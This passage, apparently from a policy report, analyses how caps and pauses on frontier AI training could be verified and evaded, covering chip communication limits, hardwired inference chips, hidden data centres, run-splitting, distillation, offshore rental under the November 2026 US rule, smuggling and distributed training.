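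Five of the eight proposals that they compare include limits on the links between chips. A group of 16 H100s has enough memory to run Llama 3.1, with its 405 billion weights, so a regulator could let chips communicate quickly inside such groups and only slowly between them. At 16 bits per weight, one full set of corrections comes to 6.5 × 10^12 bits:

| Speed of the link between groups | Time for one exchange | Time for 100,000 exchanges |
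|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 4.3 minutes | 300 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.8 hours | 21 years |

Slowing the link to one gigabit per second would hardly affect most customers. A thousand-word answer is about six kilobytes, so the link could carry around 20,000 of them every second, though video would need more. The main weakness is that developers can train with fewer or smaller data exchanges, and slow links would give them a strong reason to improve those methods. An owner could also add a faster cable, so the limit would have to be built into the chip or protected by seals and cameras.

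Manufacturers could make chips that are useful only for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility as medium and estimates that it would take one to four years. Groq and Amazon already sell chips specialised for inference, but such chips can still be capable of training. One engineer has described how to train on Amazon's, so a chip meant to reassure inspectors would have to be deliberately designed to be bad at training.

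Existing chips could also be retrofitted to run only inference. Their owners would slow the links between chips, and new firmware would block any model that an authority had not signed. This could happen sooner than a change in manufacturing, but the hardware would still be capable of training, and a government that controlled the building might find a way to undo the changes.

### The hardwired pause

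In a working paper in early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause". Training of new frontier models would stop for perhaps ten years while inference-only chips replaced the older ones. The researchers include the three Berkeley professors who proposed the research reserves.

Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the authors, told the science magazine Nautilus that the new chips would restrict certain operations that training needs but inference doesn't. To train a model, a chip has to calculate a correction for every weight and store the new value. The most extreme design builds the weights permanently into the circuits, so nothing can change them. Engineers are already interested in such chips for other reasons. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive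 Substrates* (2025), from a group of mostly Chinese researchers, proposes one to reduce the energy that language models use.

Model-specific chips are not very attractive today because developers replace their models often. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* points out that a pause would remove that problem. But the weights on these chips can't be changed. If someone discovered how to make an approved model help with cyberattacks, its owner could filter the questions and answers but would have to replace the chips to correct the model itself.

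The plan depends on a few suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it buys their mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a government could hardly import one in secret. William Fithian, a statistician and another co-author, adds that existing chips leave a long paper trail because businesses report expensive equipment to claim tax deductions. Those records should help to find chips in ordinary companies, but a government hiding chips wouldn't need the deduction.

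Fithian also argues that only a huge violation would matter. He estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

This argument gets weaker every year. If training methods improve threefold a year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today could be done in the same time with about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. With a twofold improvement, it would need about 100 chips after ten years. Methods might improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. A cheater would also presumably want to go well beyond Astra, which would take more chips. The paper accepts that the pause could last "a decade or more" only if training efficiency doesn't improve too quickly. Ten years therefore looks optimistic without some limit on research into methods.

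The early years would be risky for a different reason. The old chips would still be in use, and Fithian acknowledges that the tools for checking them will take time to become reliable. The authors also warn that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists, since nobody could train a competing model. Governments would have to regulate their prices, or perhaps give several companies the right to make chips for the same model.

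### Chips outside the system

Inspectors can check a chip or build a limit into it only if they know it exists. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding chips that are elsewhere. They find that existing proposals focus more on the first task than on the other two.

They expect monitored sites to remain manageable as better methods allow dangerous training on fewer chips, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can shut a site down. Tracking new chips would also remain manageable, as long as few factories can make them. The search for hidden chips would fail first, once dangerous training needs only around 10,000 H100-equivalents.

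Large data centres are easier to spot in satellite images than small ones, mostly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site a tenth of that size can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One automatic classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

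Electricity records are no better at finding small sites. A hundred chips draw about 100 kilowatts, as much as many ordinary businesses, and there are millions of mid-size commercial customers. The limit of 10,000 chips also assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be hard to conceal.

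How much this matters depends on the cap. The times below assume 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation.

| Cap on a training run | Who proposed it | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach it | Time for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre | 7.9 years | 289 days |

Satellite images would therefore give reasonable support to a cap of 10^27 FLOP but very little to one of 10^24. MIRI's draft would have to rely mainly on informers, sales records and surprise visits. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of public images, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

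### Open problems in Plan A

Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, would combine several of these methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a version in which the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause when AI matches top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and researchers work in the open.

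The supply of chips keeps growing while everyone obeys the rules. A country that secretly diverted a fixed share of its chips could therefore catch up with the frozen frontier faster each year, even if the gap in capability stayed the same. If catching up took 300 days at first, it would take three days with the same share once the stock of chips had grown a hundredfold. An inspection system that finds cheating within two months would catch the first attempt in time but not the second. To pass the test set in *Agreements Have a Clock*, Plan A would have to ensure that each country still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. Faster inspections would help, and so would a limit on new chips.

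Even with openness about research, inspectors can look for forbidden research only on chips they monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that they can't stop a secret data centre from developing better methods and using them for its own training. Plan A relies on secret projects being slow, and therefore on their researchers making few discoveries of their own.

The software for checking chips is also at an early stage. *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, an unpolished research note, warns that it probably contains major errors. A pause that began before such tools were ready would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and power shutoffs.

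### Whether monitoring can keep states in an agreement

Good monitoring reveals violations, but it doesn't stop a government from violating an agreement or openly leaving it. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* bases this objection on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. There were five recognised nuclear states when the treaty came into force, and four more states have acquired nuclear weapons since. The article credits American protection more than the treaty for keeping US allies from building their own.

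India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its record is less damning than it sounds. North Korea is the only one of the four that signed it and then built a bomb. The record still shows that inspectors can't make a determined government comply, and that a treaty doesn't bind countries outside it.

Supporters reply that governments will stay in an agreement if cheating costs them more than it gains. The authors of the hardwired pause describe the situation in Mint as a repeated game, in which a country that cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation. A simple model shows how monitoring affects that choice. Suppose that each year of the agreement is worth *c* to a government, each year of successful cheating is worth *d*, and each year after the agreement collapses is worth *p*. The government values next year at a fraction *δ* of this year, and others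 need *T* years to discover the cheating and respond. It then does at least as well by complying if:

***c* ≥ *d*(1 − *δ*^*T*) + *p**δ*^*T***

With illustrative values of 3, 5 and 1 for *c*, *d* and *p*, a patient government (*δ* = 0.9) would comply if others responded to cheating within six and a half years, while an impatient one (*δ* = 0.5) would comply only if they responded within a year. Better monitoring shortens *T*, which matters most when leaders care mainly about the near future. The paper raises the concern that American and Chinese leaders may not be patient enough.

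The model also assumes that others can respond in later years. If a government believes a few months of secret training would give it permanent superiority, it has little reason to fear losing future cooperation. Monitoring deters that government only if others can discover and stop the training run before it succeeds, so the agreement has to make cheating slow as well as easy to detect.

*AI Breakout Time* cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb if it broke the rules. The United States left in 2018, and the deal fell apart. The author blames political pressures largely unrelated to the deal's design. Still, the inspectors were monitoring Iran, and no amount of that monitoring could have kept the United States in the deal.

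Building limits into chips could at least delay the consequences of a government leaving an agreement to pause training. If the agreement relied only on inspections, the government could start training the same day, since its chips would be ready. But if its chips were built so that they couldn't be used for training, and older chips were no longer available, it would first have to restart production of training-capable chips and install them. That would give everyone else months or years to respond.

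## Moving training to another time

Even if inspectors can see every chip, a developer may be able to do the same computing when the limit doesn't apply, or in pieces too small for the limit to cover. Much of this is lawful, such as buying chips before a quota starts or training at night because the law allows training only then. Rescheduling becomes evasion when the developer hides something it has to report, such as which weights a run started from or what a batch of inference was for.

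| What the developer does | Is it lawful? | Effect on the limit | Rule that would close the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes a run before the start date | Yes | A pause freezes the frontier one model higher | Apply the limit to models trained after its announcement |
| Buys chips early | Yes | A quota restrains less until the chips age | Count chips whenever the owner bought them |
| Divides a run into successive smaller ones | Yes, if the law counts each run alone | Defeats a cap on run size | Add up compute over the model's whole history |
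| Improves a model in many small steps | Yes, if the law compares each step only with the last | Defeats a waiting period | Compare with the last model that completed its wait |
| Generates training data during a pause | Only if the law treats it as inference | Shortens the delay | Ban later training on the data, or count its compute |
| Continues small experiments | Yes, if research is exempt | Shortens the delay, perhaps to days | Cap the total compute for research |

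### Before the limit starts

Congress can't restrict training without giving companies some warning. Sanders and Casar published their bill in September 2026, and Sanders can't revive it before January, so a company that took it seriously would have more than three months' notice. Many of the largest training runs take no longer than that, so the company could finish one before the bill became law. Agencies can give much less notice. The Commerce Department gave three days in November.

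A ban only on starting large training runs would be the easiest to get around, because a developer could start a run the day before the ban took effect and continue it for a year. The ban has to cover runs in progress too, as MIRI's draft on If Anyone Builds It does.

Lawmakers also have to decide how to treat models finished just before a law takes effect. If the law lets companies keep selling models already on the market but blocks unreleased ones, as the Sanders–Casar bill apparently would, a company has a reason to release its newest model before testing it properly. The EU's AI Act created a milder incentive to release early by giving providers two more years to comply for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI evidently didn't value the extra time much, since it released GPT-5 five days after that date. But the duties it faced were mostly testing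 and paperwork, and a ban on sales would matter far more to a company.

Lawmakers could remove most of the reward for rushing by making the limit cover models trained after it is announced, not just after it takes effect. The US Constitution bars Congress from punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them. But Congress could probably still ban companies from using or building on any large model trained after the announcement, as long as the ban began only when the limit took effect. A developer that rushed would then have spent a lot of money on a model it couldn't use.

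Chip buyers have responded to expected deadlines before. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, fearing new American export controls, had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia's A800 chips (about 100,000) for delivery that year and another $4 billion of chips for 2024. The US announced the controls on 17 October, and they covered the A800. They were due to take effect 30 days later, but on 23 October the US government told Nvidia that they applied immediately to its main data-centre chips.

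An A800 performs about a third as many operations per second as an H100. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 A800s could in principle complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 93 days. Chips bought before a rule takes effect also stay useful for years. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which the October rule also covered, and released it 14 months after the rule.

Something similar happened in 2025. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of the year. On 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export them. Nvidia said it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. DeepSeek's success had also increased demand for chips, so these orders are weaker evidence of stockpiling than those of 2023.

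Buying chips early reduced the controls' effect but didn't eliminate it. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States still has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The whole industry also can't stockpile at once, because factories can make only a limited number of chips.

How much a stockpile of chips helps depends on the limit. A cap on a run's total or a rate cap applies regardless of when the developer bought its chips. A quota can favor early buyers, as the American Diffusion Rule did by letting countries keep the chips they had already bought on top of their allowance. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power, by contrast, can cover chips installed long ago. Under a pause, a stockpile still has value because the owner can use it once the pause ends.

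### Ten runs in a row

Suppose a law bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer could do ten runs of exactly 10^24 FLOP, starting each run after the first from the previous run's final weights. The final model would have received 10^25 FLOP of training, ten times the limit, without any run breaking the law.

The developer could get around the limit by dividing the work into successive runs, and would lose very little by doing so. Because a run can stop and resume from saved weights, ten successive runs can be the same calculation as one long run with nine breaks. With 1,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s at 50% utilisation, each run would take 23 days and all ten would take about 230, as long as the undivided run.

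The law can prevent it by adding up compute over a model's lineage, meaning the model and all the earlier versions whose weights it inherited:

**lineage compute = compute of this run + lineage compute of the model it started from**

The second run begins with 10^24 FLOP already counted, so it exceeds the cap immediately. Inspectors could check the developer's account by comparing fingerprints of the weights. If the fingerprint at the start of one run matches the one at the end of another, the two runs belong to the same lineage. A developer who wanted to hide the connection would have to falsify records, a crime that prosecutors know how to prove.

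Article IV of MIRI's draft limits each run separately and sets no numerical limit on the total across successive runs. If the nine later runs counted as post-training, each would be ten times the limit of 10^23 FLOP, but the developer could add the same 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 runs of 10^23. The agency's staff would probably notice this when they reviewed the runs in advance, and could refuse permission, but Article IV alone leaves that decision to their judgement.

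Article IV requires neither a report nor approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. The same 1,000 chips could complete a run of about that size in less than six hours, and a hundred such runs in a row would reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. Inspectors at the site might still notice the pattern. The simplest fix would be to define a training run to include all earlier training of the same weights.

The EU's rules handle this case better. Article 51 refers to cumulative training compute, and the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model. The ten runs would add up to exactly 10^25 FLOP, and any further training would take the model over the threshold.

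But under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but a cap with the same rule would have a serious gap. Ten companies could each add 30% of the original compute, one after another, and together quadruple the total without any of them exceeding the threshold.

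### Capability inherited from another model

A model can also benefit from earlier computation without inheriting any weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Synthetic data is the broader term for training material that a model has generated. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses these methods alongside fine-tuning, enlarging existing models and using more compute at inference, all of which can leave a capable model below a threshold.

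| Source of capability | EU AI Act and guidelines | Article IV of MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts toward the model's total, with the one-third rule for other companies | Counts as training, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP per post-training run |
| Synthetic data | Generating it counts if the purpose is to improve the model before deployment | Doesn't mention generating it, though training on it is a run |
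| Distillation | The teacher's outputs can count as synthetic data, but the Act doesn't mention the teacher's own training | Doesn't mention it, though training the student is a run |

The EU's treatment of synthetic data comes from a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the Act, so how they counted the rest hardly affected the total. It matters much more now that developers rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

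A strict lineage rule could count all of the teacher model's compute toward the student's total. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so any model trained on its outputs would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP before its own training began. This would stop developers from using old models to get around the cap. But it would also catch almost every developer, because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text and developers can't trace each page they collect to a model.

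A workable rule would probably count the teacher's compute only against developers who deliberately generate or buy its outputs. It would have to cover purchases because a developer could otherwise have another firm generate the outputs.

Lineage rules also need to allow for maintenance. Otherwise, a model that reached the cap when it was finished could never receive a security fix or learn about recent events. Lawmakers could give each model a small lifetime allowance for later changes, perhaps the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI permits per post-training run. Even that allowance might become dangerous, because Scher and colleagues warn that a method that used fine-tuning compute much more effectively would be a major risk to their agreement.

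Waiting periods have a similar weakness. Amodei's rule would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose a regulator defined that as a gain of three points on a capability index, and a company improved its model by one point a month. If officials compared each version only with the one before, no version would have to wait, even though the model would gain 12 points in a year. Officials should compare each version with the last one that completed its waiting period. The rule should also cover unfinished models, or a company could use one for research while its training continued.

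Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. A rule that exempted small improvements would cause a shorter delay.

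### Data made during a pause

If an order stops training but lets companies continue serving customers, the chips keep running and can produce material for the next training run. The AI Futures Project sees this as a pitfall of its own proposed pause.

A company could do much of the work early. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a company generates ten attempts at each task and keeps only the best. Each token it keeps then requires 20 operations per weight for generation and six for training, so generation takes 77% of the total. If the company did all the generating during the pause, it would have less than a quarter of that stage's computing left to do afterwards.

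Generating data in advance would save less in practice. Reinforcement learning usually works best on attempts from the current version of the model, so a stockpile loses value as the weights change. The company also couldn't pre-train a new model this way. Stockpiling data therefore shortens the delay caused by a pause, but it doesn't let anyone finish a frontier model during the pause.

The AI Futures Project's proposals count service to customers as harmless, so they would bar companies from training on data retained from customer use. If a company gave customers the required 70% of its compute and later trained on data from a tenth of that work, producing the data would have used 7% of its compute, more than the 5% it may use to improve its models. A company could even recruit customers whose questions made good training exercises.

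Dean and Larsen would count this computing instead of banning it. Their sample disclosure shows a company that uses 19% of its compute to serve customers, with a separate box for the 2% whose outputs it later trains on. The box includes outputs the company paraphrases before training, because rewording could otherwise easily hide where the data came from. They count that 2% in the 66% they attribute to capability work at the faster of their two hypothetical companies.

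Counting seems better for a permanent cap, because companies could still learn from customers' complaints and would have less compute left for other work. It doesn't suit a full pause, because the training allowance is then zero. The ban would also have to outlast the pause, or companies could store the data and train on it the day the pause ended.

A false label is harder to deal with than a permissive rule. An engineer could record a job as customer service when it was really meant to generate training data. Auditors with access to the company's systems could look for customers who never pay and for outputs that end up in training files. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on AI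 research needs audited records of this kind, because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

### Experiments that continue

Anthropic has continued its smaller research projects during its voluntary delay in training (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). If a law that delayed training also exempted such projects, developers could use the time to find better methods.

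If research continued at full speed and methods improved threefold a year, six weeks of work would make training about 13% more efficient. Together with the 17% to 20% that new chips could add, this would make the January run equivalent to a November run with about a third more compute.

In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a company can give up a good part of its lead over rivals and still hardly change when the technology becomes dangerous.

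A law that exempts small research runs has to limit their total compute as well as the size of each run. A cluster that delivers 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s can complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in just over four minutes, or about 346 a day. In six weeks, a developer could complete more than 14,000 such runs on it and use the results to plan the large run.

Exemptions for safety research raise a different problem, because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is revising its pre-training data and reinforcement learning tasks during the delay so that its models follow human intentions better. Cleaner data and better tasks may also make the next model more capable.

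Dean and Larsen would not exempt such work. They count any computing that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and they include experiments, data generation and data filtering. They concede that many cases are borderline. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on this broad category from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. That can't be compared directly with Lifland's two to three days, because the cap would last much longer than six weeks, but it suggests that including experiments makes a large difference to the delay.

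A limit on research compute may also slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers need compute to develop and test them (Barnett, 2025). A developer that could train only a few trial models a month would have to choose its experiments carefully and couldn't make up for the delay by running thousands of them while it waited.

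## Moving training to another place

A developer that gains too little by rescheduling its work can try doing it somewhere else. It could rent chips in another country, buy smuggled chips, or divide one training run among many sites that are each too small for the rules to cover. Chinese companies have relied on rented chips for years, because American export rules stopped them from buying the best chips but seemed to let them use those chips over the internet. Smuggling has added to their supply. Nobody is known to have trained a frontier model across many small sites.

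### Renting chips abroad

In the early 2020s the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its limits on chip sales to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An October 2023 rule had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly mention data centres that kept the chips and sold computing time on them.

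Many Chinese developers trained their models in data centres in places like Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was going to get computing power from Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips. Aolani's bankers began to reconsider the financing after BIS announced its rule on rented computing power in November 2026.

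CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when the company could train its next models. This is good evidence that Tencent trains on foreign chips, since a company has little reason to exaggerate such a problem to its investors. Alibaba warned that the rule could also affect its plans for data centres abroad.

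Estimates vary on how much of China's computing power comes from remote access. The Institute for Progress expected the share to reach 24% by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, with about three-quarters of the foreign capacity in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. In November, ChinaTalk estimated the share at about a fifth. Its April estimate, which used an earlier model of China's supply, was more than a third.

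These shares understate how much rented chips matter for frontier training, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the computing power China can use for its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days at 40% utilisation.

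### What the November rule covers

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now restricts these rentals. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. The licence requirement starts at 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s or, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips.

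A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through somebody else. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also applies when a customer from another country trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the chip supplier knew about the forbidden use. Operators may therefore need to find out who their customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information.

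The rule counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, no operator would exceed the limit, and it is unclear whether the ten sites would count as linked if only the customer connected them. At 40% utilisation, the 7,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 41 days if they could work together efficiently.

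*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this compute structuring, by analogy with people who split bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Banks report suspicious deposits to a central authority that can compare them. Cloud providers would need to do something similar, because no single provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere.

BIS also claims that some of the earlier rentals were illegal. In its view, the 2023 rule already covered a foreign data centre if a Chinese company was its only remote user or used more than half of its computing power. The agency has asked companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable.

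A company could use BIS's own record to challenge its authority to issue the November rule in court. BIS had earlier advised that computing capacity was outside its regulations. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress, according to WilmerHale. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

Suppliers have also set their own limits. Nvidia told data-centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If an operator with 100,000 H100s split its chips in the same proportion, it could still rent 49,000 to Chinese companies, more than 60 times the number that now triggers the licence requirement.

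### Chips, developers and customers

The November rule limits whom suppliers may serve, but a cap on training could depend on where the chips are or who develops the model. The United States could ban large training runs on chips inside its borders, ban American companies from conducting them anywhere, or bar suppliers from providing Chinese customers with enough computing power for such runs. Each rule would miss some training runs that another would cover.

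| Case | Limit on chips in the US | Limit on American developers | Limit on supplying Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company trains in Texas on its own chips | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| The same company trains in Malaysia on its own chips | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A Chinese company rents chips in Virginia | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the rule includes US sites |
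| A Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A Malaysian company trains a model there for a Chinese one | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if suppliers must check who will get the model |

The location rule would be the easiest to check, since inspectors can visit the building and chips may eventually be able to confirm their location. But a large American company could easily avoid it. The November rule exempts American buyers in Malaysia from the licence requirement, so a developer could rent capacity there almost immediately or build its own within months.

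A limit on American developers would prevent them from avoiding it by moving training abroad, because American law can bind American companies there, as sanctions already do. Checking compliance would be harder, because inspectors would need, for example, Malaysia's permission to enter a data centre there. Malaysia's trade minister has said, however, that data centres in the country will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A developer could also license its methods to an independent foreign company, which the limit wouldn't cover.

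A rule for suppliers can work without the host country's help, because a data centre that breaks it risks losing access to future American chips. Katten points out that the rule also covers subsidiaries, since it is based on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. But the rule depends on suppliers knowing who the customer is. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies are exploring ways to use data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. Industry insiders told the newspaper that this would be risky and that clusters large enough for training would be hard to find.

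The current rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this. For chips that China may buy, the US does require the buyer to screen its remote users and keep out unauthorised ones (Federal Register, 2026).

An American cap would probably need both a limit on American developers and a rule for suppliers. The supplier rule could require a licence before a customer from any country got enough American chips for a run above the cap, so it wouldn't have to single out Chinese customers. Neither rule would restrain a developer using chips made entirely outside the American supply chain. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to people familiar with the work quoted by Hindustan Times.

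### Smuggled chips

An operator can cut off a customer who rents chips, but smuggled chips are much harder to take back. Nobody knows how many there are. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Scher and colleagues at MIRI thought the total smuggled so far was probably between 100,000 and a million H100s.

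If the median estimate is right, and the chips were all H100s working in one cluster, the chips smuggled in a year could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three weeks. At the low estimate of 10,000 H100s, the same run would take almost ten months. But smuggled chips arrive in small lots and go to many buyers, so the total overstates what any one developer can use.

Prosecutions show that individual smuggling operations can be large. A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in 2025 to their part in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The arrest in California in October 2026 concerned shipments worth more than $300 million. At $25,000 each, $300 million would buy up to 12,000 H100s, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in 24 days at 40% utilisation. The accusation in the California case is still unproven, and we can't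 tell from court cases how many shipments the authorities missed.

Hindustan Times reports that China has built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, though insiders say these clusters fall far short of the demand for training. Tom's Hardware mentions that B300 chips, an advanced Blackwell type, were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

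The models themselves may also contain evidence. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of the use of Blackwell chips. The developers could only have rented or smuggled those chips, and it isn't possible to tell which from these signs.

Restrictions on renting chips abroad will probably lead to more smuggling. A Chinese company had less reason to pay someone to carry a chip into China while it could use one in Malaysia, apparently without breaking the law. On balance, the restrictions could make a cap on training harder to enforce, because inspectors know where a rented cluster is but may not know where smuggled chips are.

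### Why scattered sites have to stay in touch

Distributed training splits one run across several places. Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish it from decentralised training, in which a community of independent contributors supplies the computers. A decentralised run may have no single operator whom a regulator could order to stop.

In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a complete copy of the model on different text, so the copies soon begin to differ. If the sites never combined their results, the developer would end up with many poorly trained models instead of one good one. Chips in a data centre avoid this by averaging their corrections to the model after every step, over links that carry 400 gigabits per second or more.

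An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for this. For a model with 160 billion weights, one full set of corrections at 16 bits each comes to 2.56 × 10^12 bits, which would take seven hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site take several steps alone before it exchanges anything, and by compressing what it sends:

**average sending time per step = size of the update ÷ (compression × steps between exchanges × link speed)**

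Compressing the updates 150-fold and exchanging them only after every 19 steps cuts the seven hours to an average of about nine seconds per step. The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google published in 2023. In a later version, the sites keep training while their updates travel, and a 2026 version can continue when some sites fail.

Less frequent exchanges let the copies drift further apart, so the run wastes some of its compute. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models the useful share as:

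**useful share = 1 − *α* × log₁₀(steps between exchanges)**

For a model with 250 billion weights, *α* is about 0.05. Exchanging updates every 50 steps instead of every step then cuts the traffic fiftyfold and wastes only about 9% of the compute.

Adding more sites usually wastes much more compute. When hundreds of copies of a model train on different text, their corrections can point in different directions, and the average may be worse than any of them. Rahman estimates that this wastes between 10% and 85% of the compute, depending on the model's size and the number of copies.

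As of May 2026, the largest published run using the DiLoCo approach was Covenant-72B, which trained a model with about 73 billion weights over the internet using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is roughly 0.1% of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used in the largest runs of 2025, so Astral Codex Ten's figure for decentralised training is about right. If frontier runs have kept growing four- to five-fold a year, the share is now closer to 0.02%. The model matched the quality of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, but the run was already about half the size of the smallest runs that MIRI's draft treaty would ban.

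Linking a few large data centres is easier than linking hundreds of small ones. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who found it technically feasible to train one model across 23 large sites joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre and drawing a total of 10 gigawatts. A developer could use such links to spread a run over several countries and keep each part below the national cap. To prevent this, each government would have to count the whole run toward its cap if any part took place on its territory, and it would need its neighbours' records to do so.

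*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with only about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. This is one of its reasons for tracking chips rather than data centres.

### MIRI's hidden network

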